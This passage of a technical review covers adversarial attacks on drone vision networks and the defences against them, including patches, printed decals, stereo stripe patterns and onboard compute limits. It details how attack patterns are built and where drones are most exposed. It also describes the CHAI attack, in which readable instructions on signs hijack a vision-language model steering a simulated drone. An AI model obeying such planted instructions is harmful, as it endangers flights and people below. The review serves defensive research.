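# Defending onboard vision in drones and other constrained platforms against adversarial attacks

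## How a drone's vision is attacked and where a defence can act

Many small drones carry a camera and a computer that runs a neural network on the images during flight. The network may count cars, follow a moving target or find a landing pad, and its output can steer the drone. An attacker can make such a network give a wrong answer by altering an image, often in a way that a person would overlook or take for decoration. The altered image is called an *adversarial example*. If the change is a printed or overlaid pattern in one area of the scene, that pattern is called an *adversarial patch*.

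An attacker can target a drone's vision network without access to the drone, for example by putting a printed sheet of paper on a car roof for the camera to capture. Encrypting the radio link does not prevent this, because the attack enters through the camera.

*Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) surveyed 237 papers, 115 of them on defence. Only 33 of those 115 dealt specifically with autonomous systems such as cars and robots. The rest came from general computer vision, where the computer doesn't have to fly. Small drones weigh under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), as defined in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026), and their limits on size, weight and power also limit the time and memory a defence can use. So it matters where in the processing a defence acts,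 which is easiest to see by following a single image.

### From the camera to the flight command

The camera captures a frame, and the onboard computer shrinks it to the size the network accepts. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, for example, Woo and Lee (2026) pad each aerial image to a square and resize it to 256 by 256 pixels before passing it to their car detector. Resizing removes detail from both the cars and any adversarial patch.

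The next stage is the *object detector*, a network that draws boxes around objects and names them. YOLOv3, an older but widely used detector that Woo and Lee chose for their tests, proposes boxes at three scales and gives each a score from 0 to 1 for its *confidence* that the box contains an object (usually called "objectness" in work on YOLOv3). The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, often 0.50, and then removes duplicates that overlap a better box. An attacker can therefore hide a car by lowering its score from 0.90 to 0.45, without making it look like something else.

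A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into one path per object. It can fill in a frame or two in which the detector misses the target, so a patch that fools the detector only occasionally may have no effect. A tracker can also carry a wrong box forward, and the FlyTrap tests on commercial drones target the tracking stage.

Last, the flight controller turns positions into motion. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, document this step for a simulated drone that lands by camera. A network looks at the image from the downward-facing camera and estimates where the landing pad lies relative to the drone. The controller takes the difference $e$ between the pad's position and the drone's own and turns it into a velocity command $v$. The general rule adds up three terms: the difference itself, its rate of change $\dot{e}$ and its running total over time.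 Salman and colleagues gave the first two a weight of 5 and the third a weight of 0, which leaves

$$v = 5e + 5\dot{e}$$

This formula treats a false offset exactly like a true one. The first term multiplies the offset by five and outputs the result as a velocity, and no term depends on whether there is a pad in the picture. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues regard this tight coupling as typical of autonomous systems, where one model's output goes straight into planning and control with little human oversight or redundancy.

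### Adversarial examples and patches

Training a network means adjusting its weights $\theta$ until a loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the answers are, becomes small. An attack leaves the weights alone and changes the input until the loss becomes large. Salman and colleagues write the adversarial change as

$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

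where $x$ is the original image, $y$ the correct answer, $f_\theta$ the network and $\delta$ the change. The constraint sits in $\Delta$, the set of changes open to the attacker. In the classic case $\Delta$ allows every pixel to change, but none by more than a small amount $\epsilon$, so the result looks like the original. Somebody who wants to use that kind of change on a drone has to get at the image after the camera has captured it, which is a tall order.

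With a patch the attacker may change pixels as much as he likes, but only inside one area. Let $m$ be a mask that equals 1 inside the area and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ the pattern. The attacked image is then

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

with $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Since nothing outside the area changes, the attacker can print $p$ and lay it down where the drone will fly.

The choice of $\Delta$ also determines what a defence can guarantee. A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits, such as a single patch below a given size, can change the result. The proof does not cover a larger patch or two patches.

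A patch's published strength also depends heavily on whether it was fitted to a single image or has to work on every vehicle and from every height. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) compared the two cases on a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes, using 24 simulated views of pickup trucks from above. Patterns fitted to one view each, with free choice of colours, succeeded on all 24 and erased 47.0 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A single pattern for all vehicles, in printable colours, succeeded on 42 per cent of the views and mostly suppressed the pixels it covered, erasing only 3.0 per cent of those outside.

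A decal on a real car has to use one fixed pattern for every frame. Patches fitted to single images are stronger attacks than printable ones, but they also have different colours and finer detail. A defence that copes with them will therefore not necessarily work against the weaker, smoother decal.

### What the attacker knows

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, assume the attacker has the complete detector, including its architecture, weights and loss function. They reasonably point out that the operator may have taken the detector from an open-source project, or that the attacker may have obtained a copy and reverse-engineered it. This assumption is also the worst case for the defender.

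An attacker without such access can build the patch on another model and use it against the drone's. This is a *transfer attack*, and it is generally weaker than one built on the drone's own model. In one simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, a decal built on one segmentation network raised the success rate on that network by 0.152 over a plain decal. On a second network with the same decoder but a different backbone, it raised the rate by 0.032.

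Whether an attacker knows the defence is separate from whether they know the detector. Suppose a filter $D$ cleans each image before it reaches the detector $f$. An attacker who does not know about the filter maximises $L(f(x'), y)$, and $D$ may well remove the resulting pattern. An attacker who knows about it maximises $L(f(D(x')), y)$ instead, and so searches for patterns that survive the filter. This is a *defence-aware*, or adaptive, attack. Good results against transfer attacks, or against patches made before the defence existed, do not show whether the defence can withstand this kind of attack. A defender whose software is public should want to see results against defence-aware attacks first.

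### Keeping score

The most direct measure of an attack is the *attack success ratio* (ASR), the share of previously detected objects that the attack hides. *Average precision* (AP) runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right; its mean over object classes is called mAP. *Clean performance* is how well the system works when nobody attacks it. It deserves as much attention as the ASR, since the defence runs on every flight and most flights meet no attacker. The defence also increases *latency*, the time from capturing an image to having a result for it, and lowers *throughput*, the number of images processed per second.

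Aerial studies often report the detector's score itself. Du and colleagues introduced three measures for this. The *average objectness reduction rate* (AORR) applies to digital tests, where each image exists with and without the patch. It is the average of $(s-\tilde{s})/s$ over all detections, where $s$ is the score without the patch and $\tilde{s}$ the score with it. No two frames from a flight are quite alike, so for flight tests they use the *objectness score ratio* (OSR), the mean score in frames with the patch divided by the mean score in frames without it. A low OSR means a strong attack. The *normalised detection rate* (NDR) is the share of frames with the patch in which the score reaches a chosen threshold, divided by the same share for frames without the patch.

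A patch can lower a car's score without hiding the car from the detector, so an OSR is not a hit rate. Du and colleagues measured an OSR of 0.746 on one car. If a car scored 0.90 without a patch, that OSR would reduce its score to 0.67, and a detector with a threshold of 0.50 would still report it.

Any object on a car's roof hides part of the car, whatever its pattern, so Shrestha and colleagues scored every decal against an unoptimised decal of the same size. Across four object detectors in simulation, the raw ASR was 0.029 to 0.068, compared with 0.011 to 0.049 for the unoptimised decals. Between half and nine tenths of the apparent success therefore came from the presence of a decal. The researchers point out that tests of defences need the same control, because without it a defence can appear to counter the adversarial pattern when it has only removed an effect of the decal's presence.

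### How much survives printing and flight

A camera on a drone is a harder target than a camera at street level. The car is small in the image, and height and viewing angle keep changing. Shrestha and colleagues put a number on the loss of detail:

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

Here $R$ is the number of pattern elements across the decal, $s$ is the decal's width in metres and $g$ is the width of ground that one image pixel covers. With 256 elements across 2.0 metres and 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, about seven elements fall across each pixel. The decal spans about 36 pixels, and the camera averages out any detail finer than a pixel.

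Against a segmentation network used to make the decal, the simulated attack success rate (ASR) fell from 0.691 at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 0.036 at 50 to 63 metres, with the camera pointing almost straight down in both cases. Across all heights, it was 0.289 within 10 degrees of the vertical and zero beyond 60 degrees. These figures suggest that a drone is most exposed when it is low and looking straight down, as it is when landing. Object detectors showed no such pattern. Their ASR never exceeded 0.11 at any angle, and the curve for the detector used to make the decal was almost the same as that for a plain decal.

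These are simulations. The main evidence from real flights is still the work of Du and colleagues, who printed patches on coated paper and filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building (40 metres) and from a drone at 60 metres, using YOLOv3 as the detector. One patch design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof; the other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around the car. In the footage from the building, roof patches brought the OSR to between 0.197 and 0.343, while the strips brought it to 0.429 on one car and 0.748 on another. In the drone footage, which covered only roof patches, the OSR was 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746 for the three cars. These results vary too much for a single figure to describe the attack.

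Woo and Lee compared the same designs in 2026 and reported that the strips worked better in digital tests, with an AORR of 85.5 per cent against 72.6 for the roof patch, but that the roof patch worked better when printed and tested outdoors. Their plausible explanation is that the strips act through the car's surroundings and lose their effect when the car stands slightly askew or the view shifts, whereas a roof patch moves with its car. However, only the digital runs are new evidence. The printed OSR values match those of Du and colleagues to the third decimal, the frame counts also match, and Woo and Lee cite the earlier paper in the heading of their results.

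The flights also lack a control. Du and colleagues printed only optimised patches, so nobody knows how far a sheet of random colours would have lowered the scores. In their digital tests, random patterns on the roof cut the score by 29 per cent in the street scene and by 51 per cent in the car park, so a random pattern would presumably have produced some of the effect seen in flight.

In September 2026, Shrestha and colleagues collected new data in a physical test and found no transfer of the attack from simulation to print. They put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, photographed them from above with and without the decal, and used the scale to work out the equivalent flying height for each picture. In 21 pairs, that height fell within the simulated range, and the detector found the vehicle in every picture, with or without the decal. If the decal's true success rate is $p$,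 the probability of 21 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{21}$, which drops below 5 per cent once $p$ exceeds 0.133. The team's simulated success rate for views from straight above was 0.121, just under that threshold, so the result could reflect either a real gap between simulation and print or bad luck.

Even that bound is somewhat too tight, because the 21 pairs came from only seven distinct poses, and pictures of one pose under different lamps are hardly independent trials. The same calculation with seven trials instead of 21 gives a bound of about 0.35. The session's only success occurred at a very short distance, outside the range of the simulation, where the score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and warn against citing their bound for full-size vehicles outdoors.

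The two printed tests differed in method as well as outcome. Du and colleagues made each patch for one street or car park, using photographs of that place, and measured how far the score fell. Shrestha and colleagues wanted a single decal that would work on many vehicles and from many heights, and they counted the vehicles that went undetected. A patch tailored to one place and one known detector seems able to lower scores considerably from 40 to 60 metres, but neither study shows that a general-purpose decal reliably hides cars from a flying drone. Testing a defence only on digital patches may therefore mean testing it against an attack that few people could carry out, and may miss the smoother patterns that survive printing.

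### Stripes and signs

Besides fooling detectors with patches, an attacker can target a drone's distance estimates. Some drones estimate distance with stereo cameras, which have two lenses side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and computes its distance as $Z = fB/d$, where $f$ is the focal length, $B$ the spacing of the lenses and $d$ the shift of the point between the images. On a regular pattern such as stripes, many points look alike, so the software can match one stripe with its neighbour and get the wrong values for $d$ and the distance.

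In September 2026 the University of Florida reported in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* that this weakness affects several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous car's perception system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger braking. The announcement mentions drones only as machines that the same fault could affect. The team's fixes change the depth calculation itself. For conventional algorithms, a software change recognises repeated patterns and keeps the system from selecting a wrong match. The team also altered the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. A fence can cause the same error without an attacker, and a filter that looks for garish patches would not necessarily react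 to it.

Vision-language models, which take in images and text together and can choose actions based on them, can also be attacked through written text. In the attack CHAI (2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", the attacker places readable instructions on signs in the scene, and the model may treat them as commands. One test case was a simulated drone choosing a site for an emergency landing. The signs don't need a pixel pattern tuned to a network because they exploit the model's ability to read, which the operator wants it to have.

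### Five stages for a defence

A defence can act at five stages: in the workshop before take-off, in the scene in front of the camera, and at each of the three links in the chain.

| Stage | What the defence changes | Example | Cost in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | The objects in front of the camera | A landing pad with a pattern that the network recognises easily | None on board |
| Preparation | The network, before flight | Retraining the detector on images that contain patches | None, if the network keeps its size |
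| Input | Each incoming image | Finding a suspicious region and blurring it before detection | Some time on every frame |
| Inference | The running network | Switching to a more robust network when an attack seems likely | Monitoring always, the rest on demand |
| Output | The results and flight control | Checking a track against earlier frames or another sensor | Usually little computing, sometimes a delay |

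Woo and Lee suggest defences at most of these stages but tested none of them. During preparation, they suggest training with varied backgrounds so that the detector relies less on a car's surroundings. At the input, they suggest searching for abnormal patterns on vehicle surfaces. They also suggest running several detectors together during inference and checking at the output whether detections stay consistent from frame to frame. Shrestha and colleagues warn that input filters that find patches by their abrupt changes of colour may work less well on decals, because a decal that has to survive printing and distance has fewer such changes than the patches on which these filters are usually shown to work. This is a hypothesis that they did not test.

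In their survey, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues sort threats by the phase of a system's life in which they strike (data, training or inference) and, in a second scheme, by the layer they affect (perception, planning or control). The life-cycle scheme covers attacks that happen long before take-off, such as poisoned training data, and shows that retraining also gives attackers an opening. It is rather coarse for choosing a defence on a small computer. Input filters, changes to the running network and checks on the output would all fall under "inference", although one may process every pixel of every frame and another may compare only a few box coordinates. The scheme also has no separate phase for the scene. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues do consider practical limits elsewhere in the survey, where they score 30 defences on real-time capability, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and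 use of resources.

Sharifi and colleagues divide the security of small drones into communication, navigation, perception and software. All five stages lie mainly within perception, but the other areas matter most at the output stage, where a drone may check its camera against GPS. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and Sharifi and colleagues count spoofing, the sending of false position signals, among the basic dangers to small drones. An attacker who can use both a patch and a spoofed signal defeats this check.

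### Changing the scene: objects made to be recognised

Few operators can act at the scene stage, because few control what their drones look at. Some do control part of the scene, such as a delivery company that owns its landing pads. Salman and colleagues studied what such an operator could gain by reversing the formula for an adversarial example. They kept the network fixed, searched for the surface pattern that minimises its loss, and called the result an "unadversarial" object.

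In a landing test by Salman and colleagues, a simulated drone approached either an ordinary pad or one with an optimised surface, in clear air and in simulated bad weather such as dust and fog. With the optimised pad, the drone landed correctly more often and took less time. They also added small optimised patches to a standard image collection, then degraded the pictures in 15 ways that had not been used to make the patches. A patch covering 5 per cent of the image raised recognition accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points. In another test, they printed patches on an ordinary inkjet printer and taped them to four household objects. Across 18 camera positions, recognition of a toy racing car rose from 22 to 83 per cent and that of a coffee pot from 39 to 56 per cent.

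The method adds no load to the drone's computer and does not change the network. Robotics has long used printed markers for similar purposes, but those need software designed to detect them. An unadversarial pattern works with an already trained network, provided the designer can compute how the network's loss responds to changes in the object, or has a simulator to use instead.

All of these tests concern natural conditions (weather, image noise, odd angles and imperfect printing), and none includes an attacker. A pad that stands out more clearly in fog may also be harder to suppress with a patch, but Salman and colleagues did not test this. The pad's design could also help an attacker, because anyone who can photograph the pad can copy its pattern and lay out a second one somewhere else.

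## How much time, power and memory a defence may use

Most defences, unlike an optimised landing pad, use some of the onboard computer's time, memory and power. How much they can use depends on the computer. Small drones carry anything from chips that can barely hold one greyscale image to boards with 64 GB of memory.

### Three classes of onboard computer

The smallest onboard computers are microcontrollers, chips that combine a processor with a little memory. The Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone that weighs 27 g at take-off, has a main microcontroller that runs at 168 MHz with 192 kB of working memory, according to Bitcraze's *Crazyflie 2.1* specification. A greyscale image of 320 by 320 pixels takes up 102 kB at one byte per pixel, so two would not fit in this memory even if the flight software used none of it.

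For vision, the manufacturer sells an add-on board with a camera of exactly that resolution and a second chip, the nine-core GAP8. According to Bitcraze's *AI deck 1.1* specification, the board has 8 MB of working memory and 64 MB of storage. It weighs 4.4 g, nearly a third of the 15 g that the drone can carry, and draws at most 1.5 watts. A network with ten million weights needs 40 MB at 32 bits per weight. Quantisation to 8 bits reduces that to 10 MB, which is still more than the working memory, so the chip would have to fetch the weights from storage in portions. A defence that adds a second network of this size is therefore unlikely to be practical on this board.

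The middle class consists of compact modules with a neural accelerator, a circuit built for the arithmetic of neural networks. One example is the VOXL 2 from the drone manufacturer ModalAI. The *ModalAI VOXL 2* page for PX4, an open-source flight software package, lists a weight of 16 g, 8 GB of memory and an accelerator that performs 15 trillion operations per second (TOPS). The board has a thousand times the AI deck's working memory and weighs less than four times as much. It uses 10 watts while running five neural networks at once, according to The Robot Report. ModalAI has since designed a successor, the VOXL 3, around a different chip. The new board keeps the VOXL 2's outline and main connector positions, according to ModalAI's *M0254 Feature Matrix*, so existing drones should need little or no redesign.

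Embedded GPU boards carry a small version of the graphics processor that runs neural networks in desktop computers. NVIDIA's Jetson Orin family has seven modules, ranging from 34 TOPS and 4 GB of memory to 275 TOPS and 64 GB. An Orin NX module weighs 28 g without a heat sink or the carrier board that holds the connectors. The complete Orin Nano developer kit weighs 174 g, according to a reply in the forum thread *General questions about Jetson nano orin 8gb and Jetson Nano super*. NVIDIA's newer Jetson Thor modules exceed the Orin range, but they are a poor guide to what a small drone carries.

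| Class | Example | Computing rate | Working memory | Power | Weight or size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | Crazyflie 2.1, main chip | 168 MHz | 192 kB | No separate figure | Part of a 27 g drone |
| Microcontroller | AI deck 1.1 | 8+1 cores, no TOPS figure | 8 MB | Up to 1.5 W | 4.4 g |
| Module with accelerator | VOXL 2 | 15 TOPS | 8 GB | About 10 W with five networks | 16 g |
| Embedded GPU | Orin Nano 4GB | 34 TOPS | 4 GB | 7 to 25 W | 69.6 by 45 mm |
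| Embedded GPU | Orin Nano 8GB | 67 TOPS | 8 GB | 7 to 25 W | 69.6 by 45 mm |
| Embedded GPU | Orin NX 16GB | 157 TOPS | 16 GB | 10 to 40 W | 28 g |
| Embedded GPU | AGX Orin 64GB | 275 TOPS | 64 GB | 15 to 60 W | 100 by 87 mm |

A TOPS rating applies only at a particular power setting. NVIDIA's *Jetson Modules* page lists the Orin Nano 8GB at 40 TOPS and the Orin NX 16GB at 100, well below the 67 and 157 in the table. Their highest power settings have also risen, from 15 and 25 watts in NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin NX Series and Jetson Orin Nano Series Thermal Design Guide* (2023) to 25 and 40 watts now. Both pairs of figures work out at about 2.7 TOPS per watt for the Orin Nano and 4 for the Orin NX, so the extra speed requires proportionately more power. A drone that can spare only 7 watts will not get 67 TOPS.

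### What else runs on the board

A defence can use only the time, power and memory that the other software leaves free. *Vision-based Learning for Drones* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes image processing and flight control as generally running on the same onboard computer. For the Starling, a 275 g drone built around the VOXL 2, ModalAI's *New Starling VOXL 2 Product Brief* lists obstacle avoidance, 3D mapping, path planning and visual-inertial odometry, which estimates the drone's own movement from its cameras and motion sensors. The object detector runs in addition to these.

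How much a slow defence disrupts other onboard tasks depends on which processor it uses. The VOXL 2's flight controller runs on its own signal processor, according to ModalAI's *VOXL 2 Product Brief*, so a heavy image filter should not destabilise the drone, but it could still take processing time from obstacle avoidance. Tasks on separate processors may also compete for shared memory. The CPU and GPU of a Jetson Orin share memory, which on the smallest model moves 51 GB per second, half the rate of the Orin Nano 8GB.

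### Battery and heat

The energy a step consumes is its power multiplied by its running time, $E = Pt$. A filter that adds 10 watts for 60 milliseconds uses 0.6 joules per image. Over a whole flight, the average extra power is more useful. If a drone draws 100 watts in total and flies for 30 minutes, a defence that adds 5 watts on average shortens the flight to 28.6 minutes, which many operators would accept. A heavier board or heat sink uses more energy, since the motors have to lift it throughout the flight.

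Heat can set a tighter limit. NVIDIA sells the Orin modules without cooling and leaves that to the drone's designer. The thermal guide describes a cooling system by its thermal resistance $R$, the number of degrees by which the chip becomes hotter than the air for each watt it has to shed:

$$T_{chip} = T_{air} + RP$$

In air at 35 °C, a chip drawing 15 watts settles at 80 °C if its small heat sink has a resistance of 3 °C per watt. At 25 watts it would reach 110 °C, which exceeds NVIDIA's limits. Software lowers the CPU and GPU clock speeds above 99 °C, and the module switches itself off at 105 °C. This heat sink can therefore sustain only about 21 watts, even if the data sheet lists a higher power setting. After a thermal shutdown, somebody has to press the power button or send an equivalent signal, which is a serious problem if the computer was flying the drone.

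Boards other than the Jetson can also overheat. A VOXL 2 user reported that a board in an enclosure seemed to slow down once its processor reached 95 degrees (Metzmeier, 2026, *Voxl2 Thermal Throttling and Heat Dissipation Methods*). In *VOXL2 Thermal Performance*, ModalAI recommends prioritising airflow, either from a fan or from the propellers.

A defence can pass a one-minute bench test and still slow down ten minutes into a flight. If the board halves its clock speeds as it heats up, a step that took 60 milliseconds may take about 120. A useful timing test runs for as long as the flight, with the board in the same housing and at the same air temperature.

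### Latency, throughput and distance

Each image passes through a series of steps with running times $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n$. Its latency is the sum of those that the result has to wait for:

$$L = t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_n$$

Throughput depends on how the steps share the hardware. If they take turns on one processor, the next image can start only when the last one has finished. If each step has its own processor, the slowest step sets the pace:

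$$F_{sequence} = \frac{1}{t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_n} \qquad F_{parallel} = \frac{1}{\max(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n)}$$

A drone flying at speed $v$ covers a distance $d = vL$ in the time $L$ between capturing an image and having the result. It cannot respond to anything new in the scene until it has flown that distance.

If a detector needs 30 milliseconds per image and a filter in front of it needs another 60, a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 0.9 metres before the detector finishes processing an image. Without the filter, it would travel 0.3 metres.

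| | Detector alone | Filter and detector in sequence | Filter and detector in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 30 ms | 90 ms | 90 ms |
| Distance flown blind | 0.3 m | 0.9 m | 0.9 m |
| Throughput | 33 FPS | 11 FPS | 17 FPS |

The second processor raises the frame rate by half but does not shorten the delay. Suppose the first image enters the filter at 0 milliseconds, reaches the detector at 60 and produces a result at 90. With the two steps running in parallel, the second image enters the filter at 60, while the detector is processing the first, and its result arrives at 150. Results now come every 60 milliseconds, but each describes a scene that is 90 milliseconds old, because every image still has to pass through both steps. The delay gets shorter only if one of the steps becomes faster or the result no longer has to wait for it.

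A higher frame rate does help, because the drone uses each result until the next one arrives, while the image behind it gets older. That image can be up to 180 milliseconds old in sequence (90 of latency and 90 of waiting), compared with 150 in parallel. The tracker also has smaller gaps to bridge, since the drone flies 0.6 metres between results instead of 0.9.

The filter can also fall behind the camera. A camera that delivers 30 images per second produces one every 33 milliseconds, but the filter takes 60 milliseconds to process each one. If the software queues the surplus, each image waits about 27 milliseconds longer than the one before. After one second the wait has grown to 0.8 seconds, and the drone flies nearly 9 metres before it gets the result. Software for a drone should therefore discard old images and process the newest. Counting processed frames won't reveal the delay, because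 the count is the same with or without a queue.

All of this assumes that a detector's running time is fixed, but in real detectors it varies. In *Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems*, Canady, Zhou and colleagues found that YOLOv3 ran faster as the attack on its images grew stronger, and they suspect this was because the network produced fewer boxes. An attacker can also slow a detector down by making it produce many more boxes, so for safety the longest processing time for a frame matters more than the average.

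### Costs on the ground and costs in flight

An operator does some of the work once, on the ground. Collecting images, labelling the objects in them and training the network can take days on a large computer without using any of the drone's battery. Canady and colleagues trained their detectors on a desktop machine with an 8 GB graphics card, then ran them on a Jetson TX2, an older embedded board. They used adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images as well as clean ones. The first version added attacked images to the training set, which grew from 16,551 images to more than 26,000. The second randomly replaced clean images with attacked ones and needed 15 to 25 training iterations, compared with more than 100 for ordinary training.

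Runtime overhead recurs on every frame. At 11 FPS, the filter in the example runs about 13,000 times in a 20-minute flight. Memory is also part of this overhead, because a backup network that must be ready immediately occupies memory for the whole flight, even if the drone never uses it.

Sharifi and colleagues compare defences for small drones without separating the computation needed for training from that needed in flight. They rate input filtering as low in computing demand and adversarial training as high, and call the demands of adversarial training prohibitive for drones with limited resources. That would be right if the drone had to train its own network. But a retrained network of the same size does about as much arithmetic per image as before, so filtering can add more work for the onboard computer than adversarial training does. The low rating suits a simple blur, while a filter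 that first searches the image for a patch may need far more computation.

Retraining can also add delay in flight. In the tests by Canady and colleagues, the retrained YOLOv3 took somewhat longer per image than the ordinary one. Retraining also seems to help smaller networks less. With the first version of their method, mean average precision on attacked images rose by up to 17 percentage points for the full YOLOv3 but by only 1 to 2 for YOLOv3-tiny, a smaller version made for weak hardware. They attribute the difference to the smaller number of weights. If they are right, a drone with too little memory for a second network also gains less from retraining the first.

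### Sending the images to a ground station

A drone could also send its images to a larger computer on the ground and wait for the answer. This is *offloading*, and it is most tempting for the smallest drones. The latency then becomes

$$L = t_{encode} + t_{up} + t_{ground} + t_{down}$$

for compressing the image, sending it, processing it and returning the result. Offloading saves time only if the faster computer gains more than the other three terms cost. Canady and colleagues measured roughly 10 to 80 milliseconds per image on their desktop machine and 50 to 350 for the same models on the Jetson TX2. If the fastest model on one machine was also the fastest on the other, and likewise for the slowest, the gain ranged from about 40 to 270 milliseconds. A link with 100 milliseconds of total delay would have helped the slow models and harmed the fast ones. Canady and colleagues left offloading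 itself to future work and did not measure a link. On a current board the gain would probably be smaller, because the onboard computer has become faster.

Compressing video also uses computing resources. Uncompressed colour video at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 30 frames per second amounts to 1.5 gigabits per second, too much for a small drone's radio. The Orin NX has a hardware encoder, but the Orin Nano has to encode on its CPU. NVIDIA states that encoding such video takes one or two of the Nano's six CPU cores, which a defence might otherwise have used. The modem also draws power. In the forum thread *VOXL2 Max Power Draw*, ModalAI staff explain that they leave it to the designer to add up the consumption of all plug-in boards.

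The more serious objection to running the defence on the ground is that an attacker can cut the link. Many small drones share the unlicensed 2.4 and 5 GHz bands with Wi-Fi, and Sharifi and colleagues report that even a jammer of moderate power can cause heavy packet losses or break the connection. Frequency hopping, in which the radio keeps changing channel, is light enough for small drones, but a jammer that senses the pattern can follow it. Antenna arrays that cancel out the jammer are usually too large and heavy. When the control link fails, the autopilot may hover, fly home or make a forced landing, depending on its settings. The drone also loses any defence that runs on the ground, so it may have to land with its detector unprotected.

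Offloading can also expose the drone to attacks that alter every pixel slightly, because the image leaves the drone. Sharifi and colleagues note that many consumer drones transmit video without encryption and that an attacker who intercepts a link can alter the data. An operator who offloads images therefore needs to encrypt them and check that nobody has changed them, and both steps take a little more time.

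Canady and colleagues suggest using the ground computer only to check the smaller model's results. The drone would keep flying on its own detector and send selected images to a larger network on the ground. The result may arrive too late to avoid an obstacle but soon enough to abandon a landing or stop following the wrong car. If the link fails, the drone loses only this check.

### Few tests on flight hardware

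Few measurements are available to fill in these formulas. Sharifi and colleagues found that researchers have tested few visual defences on the hardware of small drones. Most evaluations use standard image collections such as ImageNet and COCO, or controlled laboratory conditions. In flight, a defence must run on limited power, cope with motion blur from vibration and deliver results in time for the flight controller. Sharifi and colleagues also object that most studies report only detection scores and do not trace how an error passes through the autopilot and affects the flight.

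The choice of computer may affect a defence's accuracy less than one would expect. In tests by Canady and colleagues, detection scores on the Jetson TX2 mirrored those on a desktop machine, but the shortest and longest running times were each between four and five times as long on the Jetson. That factor is not a reliable guide to other boards or defences, because a filter that runs on the CPU may slow down by a quite different amount from a network that runs on the GPU. A board tested on a desk also doesn't have to share its processor with obstacle avoidance or shed its heat inside a closed airframe, so its running time is best read as a lower limit on what it would need in the air.

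## Retraining the detector with few images: ARMOR

Retraining a detector before flight moves most of the work from the drone to the ground, where labelled images are often the scarcest resource. An operator who wants to watch one street or car park may have a few hundred labelled images, while the strongest recent training method for detectors used more than a hundred thousand.

### Training against the worst case

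*Adversarial training* looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered each training image as harmfully as the rules allow:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's search for a harmful change $\delta$, as for any adversarial example. The minimum outside is the defender's problem, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all training images and their correct answers. The worst attack changes whenever the weights change, so the training program has to keep computing new attacks.

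No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so programs approximate it. They compute how the loss changes with each pixel, move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trim any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. With ten attack steps before each weight update, training needs eleven pairs of passes per update instead of the usual one.

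Patches take even more computation, because the program also has to find a harmful position for them. One older method, designed for image classifiers, tries $t$ positions in each of $k$ attack steps. An image with $n$ objects then needs $n \times k \times (1+t)$ passes. With 20 cars, ten steps and four positions, a single weight update would take 1,000 passes.

The other drawback of adversarial training is worse performance on clean images. A detector may have learned that cars usually stand on asphalt, which helps on most flights. If an attacker can exploit that cue, adversarial training teaches the network to rely on it less, even on ordinary images. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites drops of up to 20 per cent in clean accuracy from earlier work, and a drop of 36 per cent in clean mAP for one method designed for detectors.

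*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes an early trial with discouraging results. It tested defenses for DroNet, a network that turns a drone's camera image into a steering angle and a probability of collision, against an attacker who altered the images over Wi-Fi. According to Marcello's lecture slides on the study (2025), adversarial training increased training time from 4.12 to 16.52 hours but lowered the attacker's success rate only from 98.45 to 92.15 per cent, where success meant shifting the outputs by at least 0.5. The study also tried defensive distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the first one with smoother outputs. With the threshold for success set at 0.25, the best distillation setting cut the success rate from 99.93 to 61.24 per cent, but other settings reduced it much less.

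Tian and colleagues computed their attack images once, on the original network, and then retrained the network on them. The formula requires attacks computed on the network's updated weights, so reusing the original images may explain part of the weak result.

### PBCAT: patches and faint noise together

Adversarial training has improved a good deal since. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), short for patch-based composite adversarial training, reduces each weight update to one pass, however many objects the image contains, by using an existing shortcut called FreeAT. A single backward pass can compute how the loss responds to both the weights and the pixels, so the program improves the detector and the attack at the same time. It uses each batch of images eight times in a row to give the attack time to develop, and goes through the whole collection correspondingly fewer times.

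The attack combines a patch with faint noise. The program places the patch at a random position within an object's box, because a fixed position would reveal where the box is. It divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the 32 that affect the loss most. It then adds noise to the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice.

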